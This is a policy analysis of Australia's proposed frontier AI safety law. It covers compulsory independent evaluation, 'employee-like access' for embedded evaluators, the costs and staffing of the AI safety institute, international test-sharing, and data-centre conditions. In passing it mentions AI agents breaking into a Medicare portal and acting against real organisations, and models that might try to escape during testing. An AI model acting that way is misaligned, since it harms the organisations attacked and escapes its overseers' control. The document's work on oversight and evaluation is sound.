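On 10 November Albanese and three of his ministers announced that the government would legislate safety and security obligations as part of the Australian AI Standards. The obligations would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman lists six obligations and matches each to a recommendation in the committee's letter.

| What a company would have to do | What the government has yet to settle |
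|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Which controls would be enough |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | What counts as a serious risk |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Who evaluates, with what access, and when |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | What counts as an incident, and how many hours or days the company has |
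| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | How much it may keep confidential |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | How long it has to comply |

The first obligation would have been the most relevant to the Medicare break-in, since it covers models still in training. The third could do little about such a model if the law required evaluation only before release.

None of the six is a power to stop a release. Eight days later, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for such a power in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wanted a regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Australian bill may yet include a similar power. Without one, a company could receive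 an alarming evaluation, release the model anyway and argue afterwards about whether it had managed the risk.

A new regulator would enforce the obligations, and the Australian institute would provide technical expertise. Separating the two jobs makes sense because developers will probably speak more freely to testers who can't fine them. It is less clear who would do the evaluations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said the institute would do them, but the committee had asked for independent experts inside the companies. A duty to "allow independent evaluation" could also cover a private testing firm that the developer hires.

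The government has not defined a frontier AI company. Piper Alderman suggests that the definition could depend on the computing used in training, a model's capability or a company's revenue. Computing is the easiest to check, and the EU's AI Act uses it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But a developer can stay under that threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. A definition based on capability is closer to the danger, but someone would have to evaluate a model to determine whether its evaluation was compulsory. A revenue threshold would miss a new company with a powerful model and few customers. A computing threshold would probably work best if the regulator could also add particular models by name.

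The phrase "operate in Australia" raises another problem. It clearly covers a company with a Sydney office and Australian subscribers, but it may not cover a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights and has no staff, customers or bank account in the country, even though any Australian could download the model.

Albanese promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts. In late November Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, the kind of law Weatherall had urged in July, and its penalties give some idea of the possible scale. The law covers AI chatbots and has a maximum fine of 5 per cent of global turnover, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). For a company with revenue of US$20 billion, that would be US$1 billion. It would be odd if the maximum fine for concealing a model that could attack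 hospitals were lower than the one for a chatbot that harmed a teenager.

The timetable has already slipped. In October the government aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By late November ABC News expected only draft laws in early 2027, as ASPI noted, and dpa-AFX's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* (2026) reported that Albanese had named no start date for the obligations. The Digital Duty of Care gives companies a year to prepare. If the AI law did the same and passed in mid-2027, compulsory evaluation would begin in mid-2028.

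### What "employee-like access" would involve

The committee had published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, by 24 November, when Dynamic Business covered it in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report's 46 recommendations do not bind the government. The first six contain most of the measures for frontier AI: a risk-based framework with penalties, a standing parliamentary committee, more money for the Australian institute, active monitoring of risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing.

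Piper Alderman reports that the committee envisaged embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Unlike an outside tester with a week's access to the finished model, they could attend the meeting where staff decide whether a model is ready, read the results of the company's own tests and ask why an agent in training has a live internet connection.

The phrase needs a definition, because employees don't all have the same access. A safety researcher may be able to run a model with its safeguards off, while someone in sales sees only the public version. Probably very few people at any developer can copy the weights. A company could give an evaluator some form of staff access and still withhold every record that mattered. The law could prevent this by listing the records and systems an evaluator must be able to see, such as training logs and internal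 test results.

The committee suggested that companies that train their models outside Australia could instead meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. Since developers train essentially all frontier models overseas, this exception would be the usual route for years.

It could also be much weaker. A British team that tests a model for a week does not have employee-like access, and if its report satisfied the Australian requirement, most companies would choose that route. Some members of the network also have no right of access to pass on. The British MPs listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in their own country's safeguards, so Australia would be relying on Britain for access that Britain has no legal power to demand.

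An Australian law might improve Britain's position a little. If a developer needed a report from a member of the network before it could sell in Australia, it would have a new reason to let UK AISI test its models. But UK AISI would not be obliged to do the work, and it might reasonably prefer to use its staff for British priorities.

To encourage companies to report incidents, the committee recommended extending "limited-use protections", which stop regulators from relying on a company's own report to penalise it. The letter had discussed these protections for information that companies disclose voluntarily, and the final report also applied the idea to information they must disclose.

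Under such a rule, regulators could still investigate independently. They could not have used OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal to fine the company, but they could have used Services Australia's server logs. This is a reasonable compromise when the victim has its own records. If a model misbehaves entirely inside a developer's systems, the developer's report may be the only evidence in Australia, and the protection comes close to immunity unless embedded evaluators or a foreign regulator can provide other evidence. The government has accepted a recommendation from its rapid review to explore similar protections, but did not mention them in the November announcement.

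### One release under the scheme

Suppose an American company trains a closed model in California and plans to release it worldwide in April 2029, and that Parliament has adopted both the government's six obligations and the committee's design for evaluation. The table shows how the release would proceed and who outside Australia could prevent each step from working.

| Stage | What should happen | Who could prevent it |
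|---|---|---|
| Training | Embedded evaluators watch for risks, and the company reports incidents to Canberra | The company, which holds the logs; the US government, if it bars foreigners from the model |
| Deciding whether the law applies | The company discloses its computing use or test results | The company, which holds the figures |
| Evaluation before release | Embedded evaluators or an institute in the network test the model | The company; the US government, if it wants the model held back; the institute, if it has no staff free |
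| Reporting the results | The Australian regulator learns what the testers found | The US government, if it classifies the findings; the company, if a contract lets it remove them |
| Sale in Australia | The regulator checks that the company has met its obligations | Nobody, because the sale is under Australian law |
| Use in Australia | The Australian institute tests the version on sale, and the company reports incidents | The company, for incidents that only it can see |

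American restrictions could disrupt even the embedded evaluators. The export order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so an Australian evaluator working beside them in San Francisco would also have lost access to Fable 5. Australia could hire American citizens for these jobs, but a similar order might bar them from telling the Australian government what they learned.

If CAISI discovered that the model could help someone build a weapon and the US government classified the details, the company could not lawfully send them to Australia. Fining the company for obeying American secrecy law would be hard to defend, and exempting it would remove the duty where the risk was greatest. The regulator might instead accept written confirmation that a competent body had tested the model and considered it safe enough to release. Australia would then know that a test had taken place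 but would have to trust foreign officials about the result.

Timing is easier to fix. If the US government finished its tests in March and UK AISI got the model a fortnight before release, the Australian government might receive the British results in May. It could let the company start selling to the public in April but keep the model out of hospitals and federal agencies until the report arrived. This would protect the places where a serious fault could do the most damage, though it would not help a business that someone attacked with the model in its first week on sale.

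According to Piper Alderman, the committee recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect Australia's access to models, even when a close ally imposes the controls.

### Whether a small market can enforce the duty

A company that disliked the law could leave Australia, but the cost of evaluation alone would be a poor reason to do so. Charlton roughly estimates that Australians spend A$5–8 billion a year on AI. If one developer earned A$1 billion of that and evaluation cost it A$10 million, leaving would lose it A$100 in revenue for every dollar it saved.

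The company might worry more about the precedent. If 30 countries each demanded four embedded evaluators, it would have 120 outsiders with employee-like access, any of whom could leak information. It might refuse Australia to discourage the other 29 from making the same demand.

Australia has faced such threats before. In 2020 it proposed to make large platforms pay news publishers. Early the next year Google threatened to withdraw its search engine but stayed. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it after the government agreed to amend the bill. The companies clearly valued the market, but they also won changes to the bill.

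Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* describes as a world first. Platforms can comply with that ban by changing how they treat Australian accounts. Evaluation would require access to offices and computers overseas, where Australian regulators have had less success. In 2024 the commissioner tried to make the social media company X hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order against X, and the commissioner dropped the case. The government has a better chance of getting that access if it makes evaluation a condition of selling in Australia, because companies can then choose whether to accept it.

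A ban on sales would be a clumsy penalty because it would cut off Australian users, as the US Commerce Department did in June. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the committee had cited that cut-off as a danger of relying on overseas AI. Developers would know that the government was reluctant to impose a ban. Large fines would be a more credible threat, especially against a company with Australian revenue that a court could reach. Companies are also more likely to delay releases than to withdraw completely. A developer could release each new model in Australia a few months late and blame the testing, and local businesses would then put pressure on ministers.

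American trade policy is a more serious threat, because nearly every company the law covered would be American. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Australia depends on those chips, but the threat did not stop Parliament from passing the Digital Duty of Care 15 months later, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover. Nobody knows how the US government would react to a law that put foreign evaluators inside its most strategically important companies. Australia could make the law easier to defend by covering Chinese developers on the same terms and accepting competent American tests.

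The government could start with its own purchases by refusing to offer a model through GovAI until the developer supplied an independent evaluation. This would not require a new law. Several companies compete for that business, so one refusal would do little harm. But a contract binds only a company that wants the work, so this approach would not protect a private hospital that bought the model directly.

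Data centres give the government a stronger bargaining position, since a company can't move a building to another country. The committee recommended licensing large facilities to enforce standards for power, water and location. Parliament could add a condition that any frontier developer using the site must comply with the evaluation duty. Parliament would have to draft the condition carefully, because the developer is often a tenant and someone else might hold the licence.

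The government is also eager for these investments. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, told the committee that the government sought "access and influence" with companies that trained models in Australia. A developer choosing between Sydney and another city could use that eagerness to ask for less strict testing rules.

Alignment with other countries looks more promising than any of these, because it reduces the cost of complying and the fear of setting a precedent. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

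These powers are mainly for investigating a suspected risk or breach, so Europe will not necessarily test every new model. But they apply in a market of about 450 million people, which is much harder for a developer to abandon than Australia's market of 28 million. If Australia accepted an evaluation prepared for Brussels, a developer would have little extra work and little reason to leave. Australia would have to accept Europe's choice of questions, but it could run its own narrower tests after release.

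Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit would not replace an evaluation, but the requirement has some diplomatic value for Australia, because Washington would find it harder to describe outside checks as an attack on American companies if an American state required them too. Australia would lose that argument if the Trump administration succeeded in overriding state AI laws, as it has sought to do.

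Britain may eventually offer a closer match. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on safeguards that include letting independent experts assess how companies manage risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He hopes to complete the agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, probably after the Australian bill reaches Parliament. IBTimes UK also reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in a November 2026 essay, including independent evaluators and auditing. It would be embarrassing for Anthropic to leave Australia over the kind of duty Amodei had endorsed, though he might well object to the details.

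### Who would do the testing

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked who would carry out the evaluations. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The society wants the government to set clear capability requirements for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious incidents.

Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, told the committee that the Australian institute had already hired Australians who were working in Silicon Valley. The institute can therefore attract good people, but it is still unclear whether it can attract enough of them.

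As a rough estimate, if six companies each released four important models a year, the institute would have 24 evaluations to do. If each took the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate, two would usually be under way at once. Its current budget might pay for about 30 people, perhaps eight of them testers, so each evaluation would have about four. Those four would have to cover hacking, biology and everything else, and nobody would be left to build new tests.

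Embedding two evaluators at each of the six companies would stretch the institute further, because it would take 12 people, more than its whole testing team on these assumptions. The institute would need considerably more money, or would have to rely on foreign institutes and private firms. Private firms could grow faster, but one that relied on developers' fees might hesitate to report unfavourable findings. To reduce that pressure, the regulator could choose the firm and bill the developer.

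The society is right that evaluators should have to prove their skill, though it has an interest in the matter because professional bodies often run certification schemes. Formal qualifications would be a poor test in such a young field. The regulator could instead give applicants a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it, much like the hidden-objective exercise that Goyal and colleagues described. Blood-testing laboratories have to pass a similar check with samples whose contents the examiner already knows.

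Developers' concerns about access to their models and commercially sensitive information, which Piper Alderman calls legitimate, also deserve a serious answer. An evaluator with employee-like access could learn how a company trains its models, which a rival would pay a great deal to know. A foreign intelligence service might also try to recruit the evaluator.

Embedding can reduce that danger, because the evaluator works on the developer's computers and the weights never leave them. The law could also ban evaluators from working for a competitor for a year or two and make it a crime to leak trade secrets. It should not let the developer edit what the regulator sees. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. If it had the same right over a report to the Australian regulator, the regulator could not tell whether the removed material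 was a trade secret or evidence of a safety failure. Giving the government a full confidential report and publishing a shorter one would protect most secrets, though the public would have to trust the government about what the shorter report left out.

Senator Pocock's dissenting report could affect evaluation indirectly, through its position on copyright. He argued that AI companies should have to seek permission before training on creators' work, and that Parliament should leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforces existing protections. Developers consider the current copyright arrangements a barrier to training in Australia. If Parliament followed Pocock's advice and developers stayed away, evaluators would have no Australian training sites to work at under Australian law until at least late 2029, and the scheme would have to begin with the offshore route.

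## The options for building evaluation capacity

At the end of 2026 the Australian institute could afford about 30 people across all its work, while the planned law might require some 24 major evaluations a year. The government could expand the institute, have it specialise, share tests with other countries, let outside firms run them, or combine several of these options. Apart from the A$100 million, which is Kate Chaney's figure, the costs and lead times in this table are rough estimates.

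| Option | Who supports it | What Australia could test | Yearly cost and lead time | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger general institute | Chaney, Good Ancestors and the parliamentary committee | Most risks, and unreleased models if developers agree | A$15–60 million for 50 to 150 people, or up to A$100 million; two to four years | Developers' consent and US policy |
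| Hacking tests with the Australian Signals Directorate | Merchant, as part of a national security role | Attacks on copies of Australian government systems | About A$5 million plus secure rooms; one to two years | Developers, for versions without safeguards |
| Interacting agents | The Australian institute and the Gradient Institute | How errors and attacks spread between agents | A$1–3 million; already under way | Models staying on sale |
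| Open-weight models | The committee, which wants more support for adapting them | Abilities, safeguards and internal activity | About A$5 million; under a year | Foreign developers publishing weights, and imported chips |
| Australian conditions | hey.paris, as a possible focus | Advice on medicines, welfare and other local matters | About A$5 million; under a year | Models staying on sale |
| Pooled testing | The government, through its agreements and the international network | Whatever the partners can reach | About A$1 million; months for each exercise | Partners' access and priorities |
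| Accredited firms and universities | The Australian Computer Society, which wants set standards for testers | Whatever the law lets them see | Developers could pay; two to three years | Testers' independence and developers' records |

### A larger institute

Chaney's case for A$100 million a year is partly commercial. In her article for Pearls and Irritations, she argues that testing and compliance work gathers around respected institutions, so Australia could win some of that business. Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, made a similar claim to the Senate inquiry in 2024, saying an institute would help create "a powerful new export industry" (Medianet 2024). Pour's company could profit from such an industry, and the developers who would buy the tests already have British and American testers closer to home. Chaney's stronger argument is that regulators without technical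 advice may become too cautious and restrict useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

Neither shows how many tests a given budget would buy. The costing below uses published salaries and prices, along with some assumptions, and nobody has proposed it as a budget.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised a salary of A$122,235 to A$172,828 in *Ai safety engineer* (2025). The midpoint is about A$147,500, and adding 70 per cent for superannuation, offices, secure computers and administration brings the cost of each person to about A$250,000.

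In UK AISI's November results, GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, a hard test, cost a median of US$429 each. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about US$42,900. Five attempts at each of 71 shorter hacking tasks would add US$3,600. Doubling the total to cover biology, safeguards and behaviour, and doubling it again for trial runs and repeats, gives US$186,000, or about A$266,000 at an assumed 70 US cents to the Australian dollar.

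The costing assumes two kinds of evaluation. In a full evaluation, ten people spend ten weeks testing one new model for several risks. In a narrow one, two people spend five weeks on a single question, such as whether a model knows Australian prescribing rules, and use A$10,000 of computing. A third of the staff run evaluations for 44 weeks a year, while the rest build new tests, handle security, advise regulators and manage. The three teams rent one, two and eight servers respectively for open-weight models. Each server has eight AI chips, at an assumed rental price of US$3 per chip per hour.

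| Yearly cost (A$ million) | 15 people | 50 people | 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.8 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Test runs | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Rented chips | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 4.3 | 14.7 | 45.4 |
| Total if a third of the staff cost A$500,000 each | 5.5 | 18.8 | 57.9 |
| Evaluations a year | 22 narrow | 5 full, 23 narrow | 20 full, 20 narrow |

The present budget would cover the smallest team, with five evaluators. They would need 20 weeks for a full evaluation, by which time the developer might have replaced the model, so they would do better to stick to narrow questions. A team of 50 could examine the handful of releases that mattered most to Australia. A team of 150 could nearly keep up with all 24 releases, though that may be optimistic, since UK AISI tested just over 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, while its technical staff grew to more than 100.

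The totals are probably too low. UK AISI costs about A$120 million a year, which is much more than these totals, although some of that pays for outside research. The totals also leave out secure buildings and laboratory studies with volunteers.

Computing prices are the least predictable part of the cost. If each run cost ten times as much, the largest team's bill for test runs would rise to A$55 million, well above its wage bill. The price could also fall, as it did from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers sometimes let testers use their models for free, but an institute that relied on this would have to stop testing when a developer withdrew free access.

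### Finding the people

The department expected candidates for the less senior engineering job to have at least three years of direct experience training, tuning, evaluating or running advanced AI, and candidates for the senior job to have at least five. Few Australians have that experience. In *Join the founding team* (2025), a post encouraging people to apply, Good Ancestors warned that the local talent pool was smaller than readers might think. Global technology companies and international non-profits were already competing for it.

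The institute also competes for staff with other parts of the Australian government. The table below includes the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS), the foreign intelligence agency. Its salary ranges come from its *Selection Documentation Data Engineering Professionals L4 EL2* and include allowances. The last row is a rough guide to salaries in American job advertisements in recent years.

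| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Engineer at the Australian institute | A$122,235–172,828 |
| Head of research and testing at the Australian institute | A$179,608–199,950 |
| Experienced engineer at ASIS | A$145,137–195,007 |
| Principal engineer or section leader at ASIS | A$171,497–232,719 |
| Research engineer at a leading American developer | Often US$300,000 (about A$430,000) or more, plus shares |

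A principal engineer at ASIS could therefore earn more than the institute's head of testing. The institute cannot match American pay for everyone, but it could pay more to a few people with rare skills. UK AISI does this with a special allowance for technical staff. A position that costs A$500,000 with the same overheads would pay a salary of about A$294,000. That might be enough to attract an Australian who already wanted to come home.

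Improving job security would cost less than raising pay. In *Head of ai safety research and testing* (2026), the department offered an initial contract of only 12 months, as it did for the engineers. An evaluator in San Francisco might accept lower pay but hesitate to move a family to Australia with only one year of work guaranteed. The institute has funding for four years and could offer three-year contracts.

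Applicants also had to be Australian citizens who could get at least a baseline security clearance. Britain's civil service opens many jobs to Commonwealth citizens, so an Australian may be able to work at UK AISI, although a British evaluator cannot apply to the Australian institute. The department could seek exceptions for work on public models. Higher clearances can take many months, especially for someone who has lived abroad, but new staff could test open-weight models while they waited. They could do this from any state capital, since the department allowed remote work.

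Secondments would bring in experience faster. Under the British agreement, the Australian institute could ask for two or three UK AISI evaluators for six months and send some of its own people to London. The Australian Signals Directorate could lend staff who already have security clearances. Developers' employees would be useful teachers too, but they should not test their employer's models or see the test questions in advance.

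For the longer term, Australia could retrain people who already have half the skills. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their networks, might be useful in hacking evaluations after working with an experienced engineer for six months. ARENA, a London training programme in AI safety engineering, teaches programmers the basics in about a month and publishes its materials free online. Ten trainees a year, paid A$100,000 each, would cost A$1.7 million including overheads. A new doctoral student would take about four years to qualify, which is too late for the first evaluations under the planned law.

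### What to specialise in

The Tech Policy Design Institute argues that a country should build leverage where it has advantages instead of trying to lead in every AI capability. The same reasoning applies to an evaluation team of 15, which could become very good at one or two kinds of test.

Running hacking tests with the Australian Signals Directorate would address the most serious danger. The directorate could help build a realistic copy of a government network without revealing the network's weaknesses to another country. It could also have real defenders protect the copy and measure how long they took to notice an intruding agent, which UK AISI could not measure in its tests on undefended networks. But the directorate would probably classify much of what it found. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a newly found software flaw secret. Hospitals and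 businesses would learn more if the institute's staff took part and had the right to publish a safe summary.

The institute has already started work on interacting agents. In *AI safety science*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists multi-agent systems and better ways to detect new risks among its research interests. Foreign institutes might share their own results in exchange for the findings. The work on agents is still more research than routine testing, because there is no agreed measure of how safely a network of agents behaves. For now, it would give little help to a hospital with an urgent decision to make.

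Working on open-weight models would teach the team to use white-box access before any developer granted it. The work could also help local industry, since an Australian company that retrained such a model for aged care would need to know whether the retraining had weakened the model's safeguards. Piper Alderman reports that the parliamentary committee recommended support for adapting open-weight models. One rented server might be enough to start, though the largest models could need more.

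Testing for Australian conditions is the cheapest way to learn something that foreign institutes are unlikely to discover. A set of 500 questions about Australian medicines would cost A$50,000 if doctors paid A$200 an hour spent half an hour writing and checking each one. The institute could reuse the set on every new model, but it would have to keep most of the questions private because a developer might otherwise train a model on the answers.

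A team of 15 would probably do best to test how models perform in Australian conditions and to test open-weight models, because neither requires a developer's permission. The small project on agents could continue alongside this work. Tests of models' hacking ability are more important for national security, but the directorate has the skills and secure rooms for them, so it should supply most of the staff.

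### Sharing tests with other countries

Australia could share evaluation work with Britain, Canada and seven other members through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Pooling can make results more precise as well as cheaper. If four institutes each gave a model 24 attempts at the same task, each could estimate the model's success rate to within about 20 percentage points. Combining their 96 attempts would reduce that margin to about 10 points, but they could do this only if they all ran the test the same way on the same version of the model.

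The members could also divide the testing by risk. Britain might test hacking while Canada tested deepfakes and Australia tested networks of agents. Each country would need fewer specialists, but a mistake by one institute would mislead all the members, so another member should repeat a sample of each test. Two or three Australians could manage the work for perhaps A$1 million a year, including travel. They could run a simple exercise within months, though the network would need longer to agree on a permanent division of work.

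Australia's time zone could also help with monitoring tests. When it is 2 am in London, it is late morning or early afternoon in Canberra. After UK AISI's agents acted against real organisations in July, both institutes need people to watch long tests at night. Each could monitor the other's overnight tests during its own working day, provided the developers let it see the transcripts.

Pooling cannot give the members access that none of them has. The memorandum with Canada also excludes classified information, so Australia would still need separate arrangements for the most dangerous findings.

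### Accrediting private and university testers

Accreditation would let the regulator use outside testers as well as the government's own. The National Association of Testing Authorities already accredits Australian laboratories for work such as blood tests and materials testing. It has experience checking methods and equipment, but it would need AI specialists to set the technical requirements. The law would also need to give accredited firms access to models, since accreditation alone would not persuade developers to switch off their models' safeguards.

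There is good evidence from pollution control that testers report more accurately when they depend less on the companies they test. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own environmental auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

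The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. AI tests are also harder to repeat than measurements of chimney emissions. The experiment still supports a scheme in which developers pay into a common fund and the regulator assigns the testers. The regulator should have the institute repeat perhaps one test in ten, including some in which the testers found nothing wrong.

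Universities have less reason to seek repeat business, but many want research grants and free computing from the AI developers whose models they would test. The regulator should make them disclose any such support. University researchers also need to publish, which could conflict with a developer's need for confidentiality, and doctoral students cannot always set aside their theses when a model is available for two weeks of testing. Universities would probably be most useful for checking methods and for questions in medicine, law and languages.

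Firms will not hire many testers before they know what the law requires. Until then, the government could pay firms to test the chatbots that agencies already use. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that local technology companies and AI experts want the government to buy more from Australian suppliers, even if that means bypassing free trade agreements. This demand is more realistic for testing than for frontier models, because Australian firms can already test imported chatbots. But breaking a trade agreement to help these firms would be unwise, because the contracts could instead require knowledge of Australian law, medicine or government systems.

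### Computing for tests, science and training

In a letter of October 2026, the parliamentary committee recommended reserving some computing capacity for national security and university research, and named health care and social services as other possible beneficiaries, according to UA.News. The final report was more tentative, proposing that the government consider whether large projects should set some capacity aside for public-interest uses. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* presents this as part of a wider plan to attract data centres and frontier training to Australia while attaching conditions to both.

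Evaluation needs a tiny share of that capacity. The costing's 150-person team would rent 64 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would use about 90 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. Tests of closed models would mostly run on the developers' own cloud services, so reserved chips would help with those tests only if a developer agreed to install its model on them.

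Scientific research needs far more computing than evaluation does. The Australian Academy of Science wants A$200 million a year for ten years to upgrade high-performance computing facilities and help pay for a very large machine shared with other countries in the region. The 150-person team's whole computing bill, including test runs, would be about 4 per cent of that. Training a frontier model would need even more computing than scientific research. A government that confused these needs might delay a modest testing laboratory until it could afford a supercomputer.

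Putting evaluation on the same machine could also be dangerous. Hayley Teasdale, the Academy's head of science policy, said strong controls must stay in place when developers deliberately lower a model's safeguards to test it. A supercomputer with hundreds of scientific users is a poor place to run a model that may try to escape. A few isolated servers would be safer and much easier to switch off.

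To set aside useful data-centre capacity, the government would have to specify working chips, a price, technical support and regular replacements. The company that owns a data centre may provide only the building, power and cooling, while its tenants own the chips. If the law only required the owner to reserve 1 per cent of the site, a university might receive empty racks and still have to buy millions of dollars' worth of equipment. If an American company owned the chips, the US government might also be able to restrict their use.

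In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the idea of reserved capacity but called it insufficient, and criticised the committee for offering no way to pay for public infrastructure. The main federal programme for research facilities has no certain funding after 2028. The Academy proposed a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, data-centre operators and the largest cloud companies. The levy would pay for public AI infrastructure and expertise, so it could probably cover testers' wages.

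The levy would raise A$125–200 million if applied once to the A$5–8 billion that Charlton estimates Australians spend on AI each year. The real amount could be quite different, depending on whether the government counted, for example, ordinary cloud storage or computing that foreign customers buy in Australia.

The levy could also fall on the same money several times. Suppose a customer pays an AI company A$1, of which 55 cents goes to a cloud company and 15 cents of that to the owner of the data centre. A levy on all three companies' revenue would collect 4.25 cents. The companies might pass most of it on to Australian customers. Parliament could avoid the repeated charge by letting each company deduct its payments to other companies that owe the levy.

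In *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation*, the Academy explains that it modelled its proposal on the levies that fund rural research. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a wheat farmer who pays a research levy may later plant a better variety, whereas an American AI company would gain much less from an Australian supercomputer. The company would see the levy as a tax, and the US government might object to it as a tax on American technology. Australia should not have to settle that dispute before it starts testing, because even the 50-person team would cost only A$15–19 million a year.

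### Early access in return for training in Australia

In its October letter, the committee proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia be required to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models. The final report extended this access to Australian agencies more broadly. No company is known to train a frontier model in Australia, so the requirement would have had no effect in 2026. The government had begun to prepare for such training in September with *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

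Developers have some reasons to accept. Australia can offer land, renewable power and a stable ally, and OpenAI is already involved in building a very large data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). An American company might agree more readily if the directorate used the model on the company's computers, could not copy the weights and promised to report flaws privately.

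Developers would be more concerned about the choice of agency. The directorate collects foreign intelligence, and a developer might fear that it would use an unreleased model to find flaws in other networks and exploit them before anyone could repair them. Other countries might then demand the same access for their own intelligence services. Developers would more readily accept a joint team with the Australian institute, under written limits on its use of the model, than open-ended access for an intelligence agency.

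The US government may have the final say, because an order like the one in June 2026 would override the condition even inside a Sydney data centre. So Australia would need American approval for named staff or agencies before the company started building.

Developers could also avoid the condition if it were loosely worded. A developer might do most of a model's training in Texas, use Sydney for a later stage and claim that the model was not trained in Australia. It could also send the directorate a weaker version with all its filters on, the afternoon before release. The government could prevent both by applying the condition to any model that used the Australian site for a substantial part of its training, and by requiring developers to give the directorate at least 20 business days with a version without safeguards. Stricter terms would, however, make companies more likely to build in another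 country.

If the government wants these terms, it should settle them before it approves a site, while the company still needs power and planning permission. Even then, a large training centre could take several years to build and connect to the grid, so the directorate might not see its first model this way until about 2029. The condition would also not cover models trained entirely overseas. Hendry reports that local companies told the committee Australia should build its own capability from the ground up instead of relying solely on American companies to train here. Work on evaluation, at least, could start with a few engineers and a rented server.
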